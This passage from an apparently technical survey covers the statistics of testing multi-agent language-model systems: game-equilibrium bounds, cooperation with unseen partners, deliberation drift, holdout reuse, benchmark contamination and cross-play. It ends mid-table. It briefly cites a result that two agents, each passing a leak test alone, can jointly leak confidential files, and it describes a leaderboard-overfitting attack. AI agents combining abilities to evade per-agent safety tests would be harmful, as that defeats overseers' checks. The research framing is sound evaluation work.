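Replacing one agent changes the inputs of all the others. If the developer rewrites the Auditor's persona, the Analyst and the Challenger read different messages from the second round on, so their earlier test results may no longer apply. With ten personas for each seat, testing the 30 personas separately isn't enough to predict how the 1,000 possible trios will behave.

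*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) gives guarantees for testing every combination of strategies in a game. Each player has a list of strategies, and each combination determines every player's payoff. The payoffs are unknown, but a simulator returns noisy samples of them. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and at an $\eta$-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\eta$ by doing so.

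If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and we simulate each combination $m$ times, the bound for finitely many candidates gives a margin of $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/(2m)}$ for all the estimated payoffs at once. Here $K$, the number of payoffs, is the number of players times the number of combinations.

Small errors in the payoffs can create or remove equilibria. However, every exact equilibrium of the true game is a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game. To prove this, let $s$ be an equilibrium of the true game and let $s'$ be the same combination after one player has changed strategy. If $u$ is that player's true payoff and $\hat u$ the estimated one, then

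$$\hat u(s')\le u(s')+\varepsilon\le u(s)+\varepsilon\le\hat u(s)+2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step follows because $s$ is an equilibrium. The same argument with the two games exchanged shows that every $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game is a $4\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the true one. The result also holds when players choose strategies at random, because their expected payoffs are averages of the payoffs in the table.

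For example, two agents review a document, and each can either check it carefully or skip the check. Each of the four combinations has a payoff for each agent, making eight payoffs in total, so with 1,000 simulations of each combination and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon\approx0.054$. The payoffs below are invented, with the first agent's listed first.

| Combination | True payoffs | Estimated payoffs |
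|---|---|---|
| Both check | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.66, 0.66 |
| First checks, second skips | 0.50, 0.68 | 0.50, 0.72 |
| First skips, second checks | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.50 |
| Both skip | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |

In the true game, the only equilibrium is for both agents to check. This isn't an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, where either agent would gain 0.06 by skipping, but it is a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium because 0.06 is less than 0.107. The estimated game has equilibria in which only one agent checks. In the true game, the agent that skips would gain 0.02 by checking, which is also well below 0.107. Both agents skipping isn't a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game, since either would gain 0.20 by checking, so we can rule it out as an equilibrium of the true game.

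The payoffs within a simulation may depend on one another, as in Areyan Viqueria and colleagues' example of a game in which snow raises everyone's payoff and rain lowers it. The theorem requires only that the weather is drawn independently for each simulation. In the panel, the questions correspond to the weather, so the developer can put the same 400 questions to all 1,000 trios. If each of the three agents has its own payoff, $K=3{,}000$ and the margin is 0.12.

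This takes 400 questions but 400,000 runs. In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) call the number of questions data complexity and the number of runs query complexity. With ten agents and ten personas for each, the margin would rise only to 0.19, but the number of runs would rise to four trillion. Computing time therefore becomes a problem long before the number of questions does. The method of Areyan Viqueira and colleagues needs fewer runs because it drops combinations as soon as the data rule them out as equilibria.

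They also derive a bound from Rademacher complexity that doesn't depend explicitly on $K$. It can be much tighter than the Hoeffding bound when payoffs rise and fall together, but at 90% confidence it is never tighter for games with fewer than 50 million payoffs.

An equilibrium predicts how players behave if each tries to maximise its own payoff, which language models may not do. The worst payoff an agent can get against any combination of partners from the list doesn't depend on this assumption. Cousins and colleagues show that if every estimated payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, so is the estimate of this worst payoff. A developer can therefore bound how badly the Analyst would do with the worst listed partners, but not with a partner that isn't on the list.

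### Learning to cooperate with a population

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) consider a newcomer that has observed a population but never met the partner it will play with. Two players choose among $N$ actions in each of $T$ stages. Each player has a type, which determines its payoffs and which the other player doesn't know. The newcomer sees records of earlier games between members of the population, including the players' types, and then plays with a new member drawn from that population. It succeeds if this partner earns nearly as much as it would in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. An equilibrium is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for both players.

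Members of the population are assumed to be consistent and compatible. A member is consistent if, whatever the other player does, its average payoff is nearly as high as it would have been with the best single action in hindsight. Members are compatible if any two of them do nearly as well together as in some efficient equilibrium.

Neither assumption is enough alone. If the members are consistent but not compatible, they may always settle on outcomes that are bad for both, and the newcomer may not learn how to do better even from unlimited records of such games. If the members are compatible but not consistent, one may respond to a single unexpected move by punishing the newcomer for the rest of the game, so the newcomer has to imitate a member perfectly.

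Even with both assumptions, the newcomer may need a lot of data. The members may begin each game with a handshake, a sequence of $k$ moves that they use to tell each other their types. There are $N^{2k}$ possible openings, and a newcomer that hasn't seen the right one has to guess. If it guesses wrong, cooperation may fail for the whole game. With two actions, a five-move handshake and all openings equally likely, the newcomer must have seen about 919 of the 1,024 openings to keep the probability of failure below 10%. With a ten-move handshake, it must have seen about 944,000.

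Loftin and colleagues also give a strategy with an upper limit on the data it needs. The newcomer imitates the population for the first $t$ stages, which must be long enough for members to reach cooperation. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner at least as much as before. Because the partner is consistent, it will do nearly that well. With $n$ recorded games and $|\Theta|$ types, imperfect imitation adds at most

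$$\frac{N^{2(t+1)}\,|\Theta|\,t^2\ln n}{n}$$

to the partner's expected loss per stage. For two actions, two types and $t=5$, this falls below 0.1 at about 36 million games. If the newcomer had to imitate the population throughout a 100-stage game, the same formula would require more than $10^{65}$. The data requirement therefore depends on how quickly members begin to cooperate, not on how long they play afterwards.

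The upper and lower limits are far apart, and both grow exponentially with the length of the opening. For agents that communicate in text, every possible message is an action, so $N$ is enormous and the upper limit is useless in practice. Language models also may not be consistent in this sense. But the theorem covers partners that adapt to the newcomer during a game, because a consistent partner does nearly as well against any opponent as it would by always playing its best single action.

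The guarantee applies only to partners from the observed population. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that earlier methods for cooperating with unseen partners also assume a particular distribution of partners, and proposes preparing for the worst case instead.

### Groups that leave their members' starting range

In some models of discussion, the agents' first opinions bound all later ones. In the DeGroot model, each agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours' opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back towards the agent's own first opinion. In both, every new opinion is a weighted average of earlier ones, so no opinion can leave the range in which the group started. If three agents begin by giving a diagnosis probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, none of them can go above 0.60.

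Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this with three agents that had to diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent first gave its five most likely diseases with probabilities. In each of five further rounds, it saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour, and answered again. They ran each of ten cases three times with each of three models, for a total of 90 runs. The probability of the correct disease moved more than 0.10 outside the range of the agents' starting values in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, it rose from 0.60, the highest starting value of any agent, to 0.93.

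Their explanation is that each agent $i$ has a hidden anchor $b_i$, an opinion that keeps pulling its answers whatever its neighbour writes. If $x_i$ is the agent's current probability and $x_j$ its neighbour's, the next value is

$$x_i+\alpha(x_j-x_i)+\beta_i(b_i-x_i).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ set the strength of the two pulls. For example, if all three agents start at 0.60 with anchors at 0.95 and $\beta_i=0.34$, they move to 0.72, then 0.80, and reach 0.91 after five rounds.

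Pokharel and Dantu tested the explanation by fitting the anchors on two runs of a case and predicting the changes in the third. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44% of the variance in these changes, compared with about 5% for the averaging models. It did no better than averaging for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes only from Llama, on one task.

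The averaging bound fails whether or not the anchors are real, but the experiment doesn't show that discussion caused the failure. It had no comparison in which agents revised their answers alone, and an agent might change its answer simply because it is asked again. Leaving the starting range didn't make the group more accurate. Llama left its range most often, yet its final average favoured the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

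In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents with different personas discuss contested questions, such as whether to increase immigration, for ten rounds. The agents began evenly split between the two sides. In matching solo runs, the same agents saw only their own earlier texts. A separate model scored each text from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

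In 98 of 108 comparisons, opinions varied less at the end among agents in a group than among the same agents alone. In 53 runs, every agent with an opinion ended on the same side. The average distance from neutral started at 0.70, then rose to 0.78 in the groups but fell to 0.60 in the solo runs, so someone who had tested the agents only alone would have wrongly predicted that the groups would become more moderate.

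These 108 runs combine three models, four questions, three random seeds and three patterns of who reads whom, so they are not independent draws, and the sample size for generalising to new questions is four. Fadel and colleagues note that their tests show consistency across these combinations but not generalisation beyond them.

Other experiments on groups of language models found similar effects. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents that appeared unbiased when tested alone developed a shared bias through repeated interaction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that coordination can amplify, create or reverse individual biases, and that the effect doesn't change steadily with group size. Testing five agents may therefore not reliably predict how fifty will behave.

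Groups can also do things that none of their members can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with a minimal example in which a forbidden result requires two abilities and each agent has only one. For instance, one agent can read confidential files but can't send them, while another can send email but can't read the files. Each passes a test for leaking files when tested alone, but together they can leak them. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and testing them over several rounds in a controlled environment.

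Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *UMAS* that uncertainty scores designed for single models can become much less reliable when applied to a group's final answer. Their own score combines the models' confidence in all the messages of a run. On average, it was 10.5 percentage points more likely than the best competing method to give a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.

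### Agents that adapt between tests

The i.i.d. theory applies even if agents persuade, mislead or imitate one another within a run, as long as they start each run afresh and the settings are sampled independently. It no longer applies when agents carry what they have learned into the next run, because the distribution of cases then changes between runs.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, study a version of this problem in which the data each learner sees depend on the models all the learners deploy. For example, two shops might use pricing agents, with each agent's best price being \$1 plus half its rival's. If both start at \$1 and update every week, they move to \$1.50, then \$1.75, and approach \$2. A test in the first week would correctly find that the best price is \$1.50, but that changes as soon as the rival updates. If the best price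 were instead \$1 plus 1.5 times the rival's, both prices would grow without limit.

At \$2 the prices are stable, meaning that each agent's choice is the best one for the data that both agents produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that under certain smoothness and convexity assumptions, there is exactly one stable point and repeated retraining leads to it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if every learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, the mixture of models they deployed over time is approximately stable. Neither result guarantees that the stable point is good, or that a test run before the agents reach it predicts the loss there.

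In a simulation, an evaluator can still use the i.i.d. theory by treating the whole history of adaptation as one run. Restarting all the agents from their initial state 100 times, with independent random conditions, gives 100 independent histories and a margin of 0.136 for the average loss in, for example, the thirtieth week. Agents already in use have only one history, so their developer can't measure how much another history would have differed.

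## Benchmarks with withheld tests, partners and tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a scoring rule that many developers use to compare their systems. Its scores can mislead if developers used the test cases to choose a system, or if the partners or tasks later change. Several experiments have checked how much this matters by withholding questions, partners or whole domains from developers.

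### Repeated use of one test set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated how reusing held-out data can mislead an analyst. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a label chosen by a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The classifier added up the 500 attributes with the strongest correlations, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation, and predicted the sign of the total. It was right on over 63% of the held-out cases, but only on about half of fresh ones.

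A short calculation gives the same figure. Each useless attribute has a 5% chance of passing the check, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. Their correlations with the held-out labels average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. The sum of these 500 attributes has a mean of about 7.6 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of about 22.4, so its sign matches the label 63% of the time.

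Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 cases is 0.014, but the held-out score was wrong by 0.13. The finite-class margin is only 0.025 even for 10,000 candidates, but it requires the candidates to be fixed in advance, and the analyst built the final classifier from the results of earlier checks. About 3,200 attributes had a strong enough correlation in the training set, and each could pass or fail on the held-out set, so the analyst could have ended up with any of about $2^{3200}$ classifiers. For that many candidates, the margin is 0.33, which is larger than the error.

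A developer of the three-agent panel can easily make the same mistake. They might try 200 small edits to the Auditor's persona, keep the ones that raise the score on the same 400 questions, and combine them.

Dwork and colleagues propose revealing less about the held-out data. If all the answers the analyst has received fit in $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible next steps, and the probability of failure grows by at most that factor. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each score on the training set with the score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. With a tolerance of 0.04, this prevented the overfitting in the simulation. When 20 of the attributes carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

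If the analyst may ask anything, the data needed grows with the square root of the number of adaptive questions $k$ instead of $\ln k$. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, notes that no method that runs in reasonable time can do much better. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles $\ln k$ but multiplies $\sqrt k$ by ten.

In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that if a leaderboard publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, the amount of test data needed grows only like $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that this method works less well when a benchmark has several criteria and users may weight them as they like, because many more submissions can then be the best by some weighting. The data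 needed still grows like $\ln k$ for a fixed number of criteria, but like $\sqrt k$ once the number of criteria is itself proportional to $\ln k$.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission assigned every question at random to one of two models. The attacker kept the submissions that looked good in the published feedback and combined them by majority vote into a final system. When the leaderboard published only record overall scores, this system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard published the scores on each task for every submission that beat each earlier one on at least one task. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

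The effect is smaller when a developer only picks the best of a short list. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two search programs to tune prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. They then scored a shortlist of prompts on separate questions. On average, the best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search program. Part of this difference is real, because the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlist, and the best prompt is probably better than average. A fairer comparison picks the winner on some questions and scores it on the rest. Averaged over repeated splits, this gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than reporting the winner's score on all the questions.

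### Re-collected image tests

Researchers can check whether years of reuse have spoiled a benchmark by collecting new cases in the same way as the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both in use for almost ten years. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

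Let $\hat R$ and $\hat R'$ be a network's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $R$ and $R'$ its risks in the populations they came from. The increase in error has three parts:

$$\hat R'-\hat R=(R-\hat R)+(R'-R)+(\hat R'-R').$$

The drop in accuracy could come from overfitting to the old test set, distribution shift, or sampling error in the new test set, which is only about one point here. One network's results can't separate overfitting from shift, so Recht and colleagues compared many networks. If repeated tuning on the old test set had caused the drop, later networks should have lost the most, since they came at the end of a longer search, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, an early network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best one fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and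 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the networks nearly regained their original ImageNet accuracy. The argument against overfitting is indirect, though, because the pattern would look much the same if every network had overfitted by a point or two.

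Some of the shift between the two ImageNet test sets came from the method used to avoid it. The researchers matched the sets' difficulty by selection frequency, the share of human labellers who agree that an image belongs to its class. An estimate from a few labellers is noisy, so an image can look clearer than it is by chance. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

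The population was photographs from the same websites, and each test set contained thousands of them. Yet the drop on ImageNet was more than ten times the margin of error, because the margin doesn't cover small differences in how people choose the cases. Two teams that write personas from the same instructions could differ just as much. The rankings were much more stable than the scores, which is encouraging for a developer who only wants to know which of two panels is better.

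### Fresh mathematics questions

Language models can have a further problem called contamination, where the test questions or their answers were in the training data. A model can then do well from memory even if its developer never looked at the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models on GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic questions, and on new questions written in the same style. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions word for word. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

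Mathematics contests supply new questions every year. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on contests from 2025 and compared the results with those on 2024 contests. On AIME, an American school contest, many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would suggest. *MathArena* attributes the difference to contamination.

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, for which Hoeffding's margin is 0.25, so a gap of this size in one model could be chance. The same gap in many models is better evidence that the two sets differ for these models. But the models all answered the same 60 problems, so we can't tell from their agreement alone whether they had memorised the older answers or the older problems were easier.

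*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports on a model that solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the newer ones. When it finished, its answer was right for 90.3% of the older problems and all of the newer ones. The paper concludes that the new problems were harder and that the model wasn't relying on memory. However, having partly memorised a solution may also help a model finish, so memorisation could explain the difference in finishing rates.

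For written proofs, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three models scored higher on problems from before their training cutoffs, but the effect was mixed or reversed for some contests. Even a recent problem may not be new to a model. According to *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest.

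### A finite-class bound for a code checker

*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) is unusual in applying learning theory to a choice between multi-agent designs. The system has four agents, which check code for logic errors, security holes, slow algorithms and poor style respectively. They are fixed programs that run in parallel without reading one another's output, and a weighted rule combines their findings. Any non-empty subset of the four is a possible design, which gives 15 configurations.

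Rajan turns the one-sided finite-class bound into a required sample size. For a margin of $\varepsilon=0.15$ at 95% confidence,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 15+\ln 20}{2\times0.15^2}\approx127.$$

The study has 99 samples of code, which widens the bound's margin from 15 to 17 percentage points. The full system classified 68.7% of the samples correctly, so the bound implies a true accuracy of at least 51.7%.

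The arithmetic is right, but the bound leaves out several things. Rajan compared the 15 configurations on only 29 of the samples, which gives a margin of 0.31. The best configurations got 23 of the 29 right, two more than the full system.

The number of candidates is also much larger than 15. Rajan adjusted the weights and thresholds by hand until the false alarm rate fell from 80% to 50%. The final detection and false alarm rates match those in the main evaluation, so Rajan seems to have used the same samples for tuning. If the weights and thresholds could have taken a million combinations of values, the margin for 99 samples would be 0.29, and the guaranteed accuracy would fall to about 40%.

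The most serious omission is a random sample of the code that developers would submit. Rajan wrote 29 of the 99 samples to resemble known failures, and the language model Claude generated the other 70. A bug is present in 71 of the 99, so a checker that flagged every sample would be right 71.7% of the time, more often than the full system. On the subset of 29, it would be right on 24, more than any of the 15 configurations.

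The share of code that is buggy also matters to a user. In the study, 79% of the flagged samples had a bug. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, that figure would be 14% if only one sample in ten had a bug. The finite-class bound doesn't cover this change, because it assumes that future code comes from the same source as the test code.

### Unseen partners in Melting Pot and Concordia

None of these tests withholds a partner. Melting Pot, a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), was an early attempt to do so. It divides each test scenario into a substrate, which is the environment and its rules, and a background population, which is the other agents in it. An evaluator can keep the environment and change the partners, or change both. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*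 (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) builds on this division.

There are two ways of mixing the agents. In resident mode, most of the players are copies of the agent under test and a few come from the background population. This tests whether the copies keep cooperating when unfamiliar agents join them. In visitor mode, most of the players come from the background population, and the agent under test has to adapt to how an unfamiliar group behaves.

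Smith and colleagues used this design for a contest in 2024. It ran on Concordia, a simulator in which agents act by writing text and a game master decides what happens. In the five environments, the agents' tasks included haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. The 25 teams could test their agents on public scenarios during development. The organisers then evaluated the agents on 14 held-out scenarios, with partners the teams had not seen. In a final round, the best agents also played with one another, so each met partners that other teams had designed.

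The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline "rational agent". Expected scores were 10 to 20 points out of 100 lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion or keeping to conventions.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher during development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overfitting to the public scenarios. Distribution shift may also explain part of the drop, because the development partners were all inclined to cooperate, while some of the evaluation partners were uncooperative. Without matching figures for both phases, we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

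Smith and colleagues give a standard error of 0.005 for the mean score, which is far too small for a claim about new scenarios. Average scores varied widely between scenarios, from close to 0.9 in one to below 0.5 in most. If the scenario averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for new scenarios is $0.2/\sqrt{14}\approx0.05$, ten times as large. Even that may still be too small, because the formula assumes that the 14 scenarios are independent and they come from only five environments. The same five environments appeared during development, with different places, times and numbers of players, so the contest sampled new variations and new partners but no new environments.

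All the agents also ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, which sometimes failed to produce a meaningful response. Sharing a model made the contest fair, but it also meant that only one model was tested. That model dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current ones, so the score of 0.426 is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Unseen partners in Overcooked

Agents that learn together often develop private conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of the letters A to D. Bob guesses the number, and the team gains 1 point if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. Either player can pass, which scores zero. A pair that trains together can agree on any of 24 codes and score 16.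 If Bob then uses the same code with an Alice from another pair, and all codes are equally likely, he is right a quarter of the time on average. The expected score is −8, worse than passing every round.

Cross-play measures this by pairing agents from separate training runs. If runs $A$ and $B$ each produce a first and a second player, the cross-play score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{2}\right],$$

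where $J$ is the team's expected reward. The population here is precisely defined, since every new training run with a fresh random seed is an independent draw from it. Ten runs allow 45 pairings of runs, but they are still only ten draws. The score applies to new runs of the same training method and not to agents trained in other ways, so researchers also pair agents from different methods.

Such tests usually use Overcooked, a game in which two chefs work together to fill pots with onions, cook soup and serve it. The most common approach is to train one agent with a varied set of partners. Ni and colleagues argue that this tends to produce a generalist that doesn't adapt much to any one partner. They instead group the training partners by how well they play with one another and train a specialist for each group. During a game, their system infers what a new partner intends and switches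 to the matching specialist. It did better than a single generalist, and its advantage grew with the number of training partners.

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, use a language model to make the training partners more varied. The model describes many styles of play, such as a chef who only carries onions, and writes a program for each. The test partners are also programs, but the researchers specified them in advance without a language model. There are four of them in Overcooked. For each of five training runs, the table shows the reward with whichever of these partners gave the worst result:

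| Training partners | Mean worst-partner reward | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| CoMeDi, which seeks incompatible partners | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| MEP, which seeks varied actions | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Agents from separate training runs | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with half-trained versions added | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the last two methods, nearly all the training partners fetched onions, so the new agent never learned to. When it was paired with a test partner that didn't fetch onions either, the two made no soup and scored zero. An average over partners can hide such a failure, which is a good reason to report the score with the worst partner as well.

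PopGen's lead over CoMeDi is less certain. A standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs gives a standard error of about 20, which is as large as the difference between the two means. PopGen also had the highest worst-partner reward in three other environments, but in one of these it led CoMeDi by only 1.41 to 1.40.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of different training partners from one to eight. With one or two, every trained agent failed almost completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the reward with the worst partner averaged as much as 39, and the average reward with all partners levelled off after four. Overcooked has only about four separate jobs, so a richer task may need many more partners.

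The result with the worst of four partners is also a weak guarantee. A fifth partner from the same source could be worse than all four with probability up to 1/5. That limit holds only if the partners are exchangeable, but the researchers chose these four to differ from one another. The tests therefore show how the agents cope with four particular styles of play. They are weaker evidence of how the agents would cope with a human player or a language model, which might change its style during the game.

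### Agent teams moved between domains

Some methods design a whole team of agents automatically, by searching for the roles and connections that work best on a few example questions. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) tested whether such teams work in other domains. They optimised a team on each of six benchmarks, one per domain, using at most 60 or 100 examples depending on the method. They then tested every team on all six without further changes. The results below are for agents running on the open model GPT-oss-20B. A second open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed similar trends.

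One method, AgentDropout, starts with every agent connected to every other and removes connections that don't help. Its team for legal questions scored 63.5% on legal questions and an average of 55.8% on the other five benchmarks. So and colleagues give this as an example of a marked decline, but it compares an easier test with harder ones. To see how much the change of domain cost, we should compare different teams on the same questions:

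| Test questions | Team optimised on the same domain | Legal team | Commonsense team | Team optimised on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 63.5% | 63.5% | 0.6% | 60.2% |
| Detective puzzles | 47.9% | 44.2% | 0.5% | 46.7% |
| Several documents | 58.4% | 57.4% | 41.5% | 52.9% |
| Science | 38.9% | 41.8% | 0.1% | 41.1% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 65.5% | 15.7% | 64.4% |
| Commonsense | 72.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 75.3% |

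On the five benchmarks outside law, the specialist teams optimised for them averaged 56.3% and the legal team averaged 55.8%. The legal team beat the specialists on science and mathematics. With the second method, AFlow, the legal team averaged 53.0% and the specialists 51.1%.

The commonsense team clearly failed because it learned from true/false questions and kept giving true/false answers when a question was multiple choice or asked for a number. The cause is narrow, and a developer would notice it after a few such questions, but a test on commonsense questions alone, however large, could not have revealed it. The team optimised on examples from all six domains did not collapse this way, though it used no more examples in total.

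So and colleagues also had a larger model classify the failures in 100 records of AgentDropout teams at work. About 59% involved agents that ignored their roles or failed to use one another's messages. In one example, a "Legal Text Extractor" tried to do a physics calculation.

Role alignment, a score used by So and colleagues, measures how well each agent does its own job without repeating the others. For each agent, it multiplies the similarity between the agent's output and its role description by 1 minus the average similarity between its output and the other agents' outputs. When the legal team moved to science questions, its role alignment fell to 22% of its value on legal questions, although it was more accurate than the science team. The researchers call this illusory coordination, meaning that the answers are right because each model is strong by itself and not because the team works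 as designed.

Across the six benchmarks, the correlation between role alignment and accuracy was between −0.10 and 0.11. A test of final answers therefore gives almost no information about whether the agents keep to their roles, and low role alignment does not reliably predict wrong answers. The alignment score depends on a program that compares the meanings of texts, and an agent that abandons a useless role may be acting sensibly. A developer who cares about the collaboration, for example because the Auditor is supposed to catch errors, has to measure it with a separate loss.

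A forecast about a seventh domain has a sample size of six, however many questions each benchmark contains. Suppose the next domain is exchangeable with these six, and we pick one of the six AgentDropout teams at random. By the transfer bound of Andrews and colleagues, there is at least a 5/7 (71%) probability that the team's accuracy in the new domain will be no lower than the worst of the 30 transfers between the six domains. That worst result was 0.1%, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. If we accept a probability of only 57%, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 35.8%. Because So and colleagues chose the six domains to be diverse instead of drawing them at random, even these figures are only a rough guide.

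## Experiments with unseen personas, questions and games

A test that changes personas and questions at the same time can't show which change caused a drop in performance. Opinion surveys let researchers separate the two, because many groups have answered the same questions. They can train a model on some groups and questions, then test it on new groups, new questions or both. The persona is usually a short description of a group, such as people in the southern United States, and the model predicts what share of the group chose each answer.

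### New groups and new questions in surveys

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset from two American survey series. They fine-tuned four open language models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, using the answers of 22 groups. They then tested the models on about 500 questions from the same panel on other topics, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

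They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, multiplied by how far they would have to move along the answer scale. Mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" therefore costs less than mistaking it for "very unlikely". These are the distances for the largest model, Llama-3-70B, with three reference points:

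| Prediction | New topics, same panel | Different survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B with the group described in its prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning cut the distance by 32% to 46% on the new topics and by 39% to 42% on the other survey, compared with the best alternative for each of the four models. The cuts are slightly smaller when calculated from the distances they list, at 32% to 40% and 34% to 42%. The improvement is large either way, but the fine-tuned model's error was still about three times what resampling real people would produce.

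They also tested one model, Llama-2-7B, on groups left out of its training, measuring how much of the gap between the prompted model and the human resample fine-tuning had closed. On the same new questions, it closed an average of 46.7% of the gap for the 22 training groups, 44.7% for four omitted age groups and 43.1% for other omitted groups. Leaving a group out therefore reduced the share closed by only about two to four percentage points. However, members of the omitted groups were still partly represented in training, because every respondent belongs to several groups. Young people, for example, contributed to the training data as Southerners or as college graduates.

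Countries don't overlap in this way. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models on answers from 46 countries to 150 World Values Survey questions. They withheld a later block of questions, all eight African countries in the survey, and a group of medium-income countries. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. For the middle column, they replaced the country in the prompt with another picked at random.

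| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country named | Fine-tuned |
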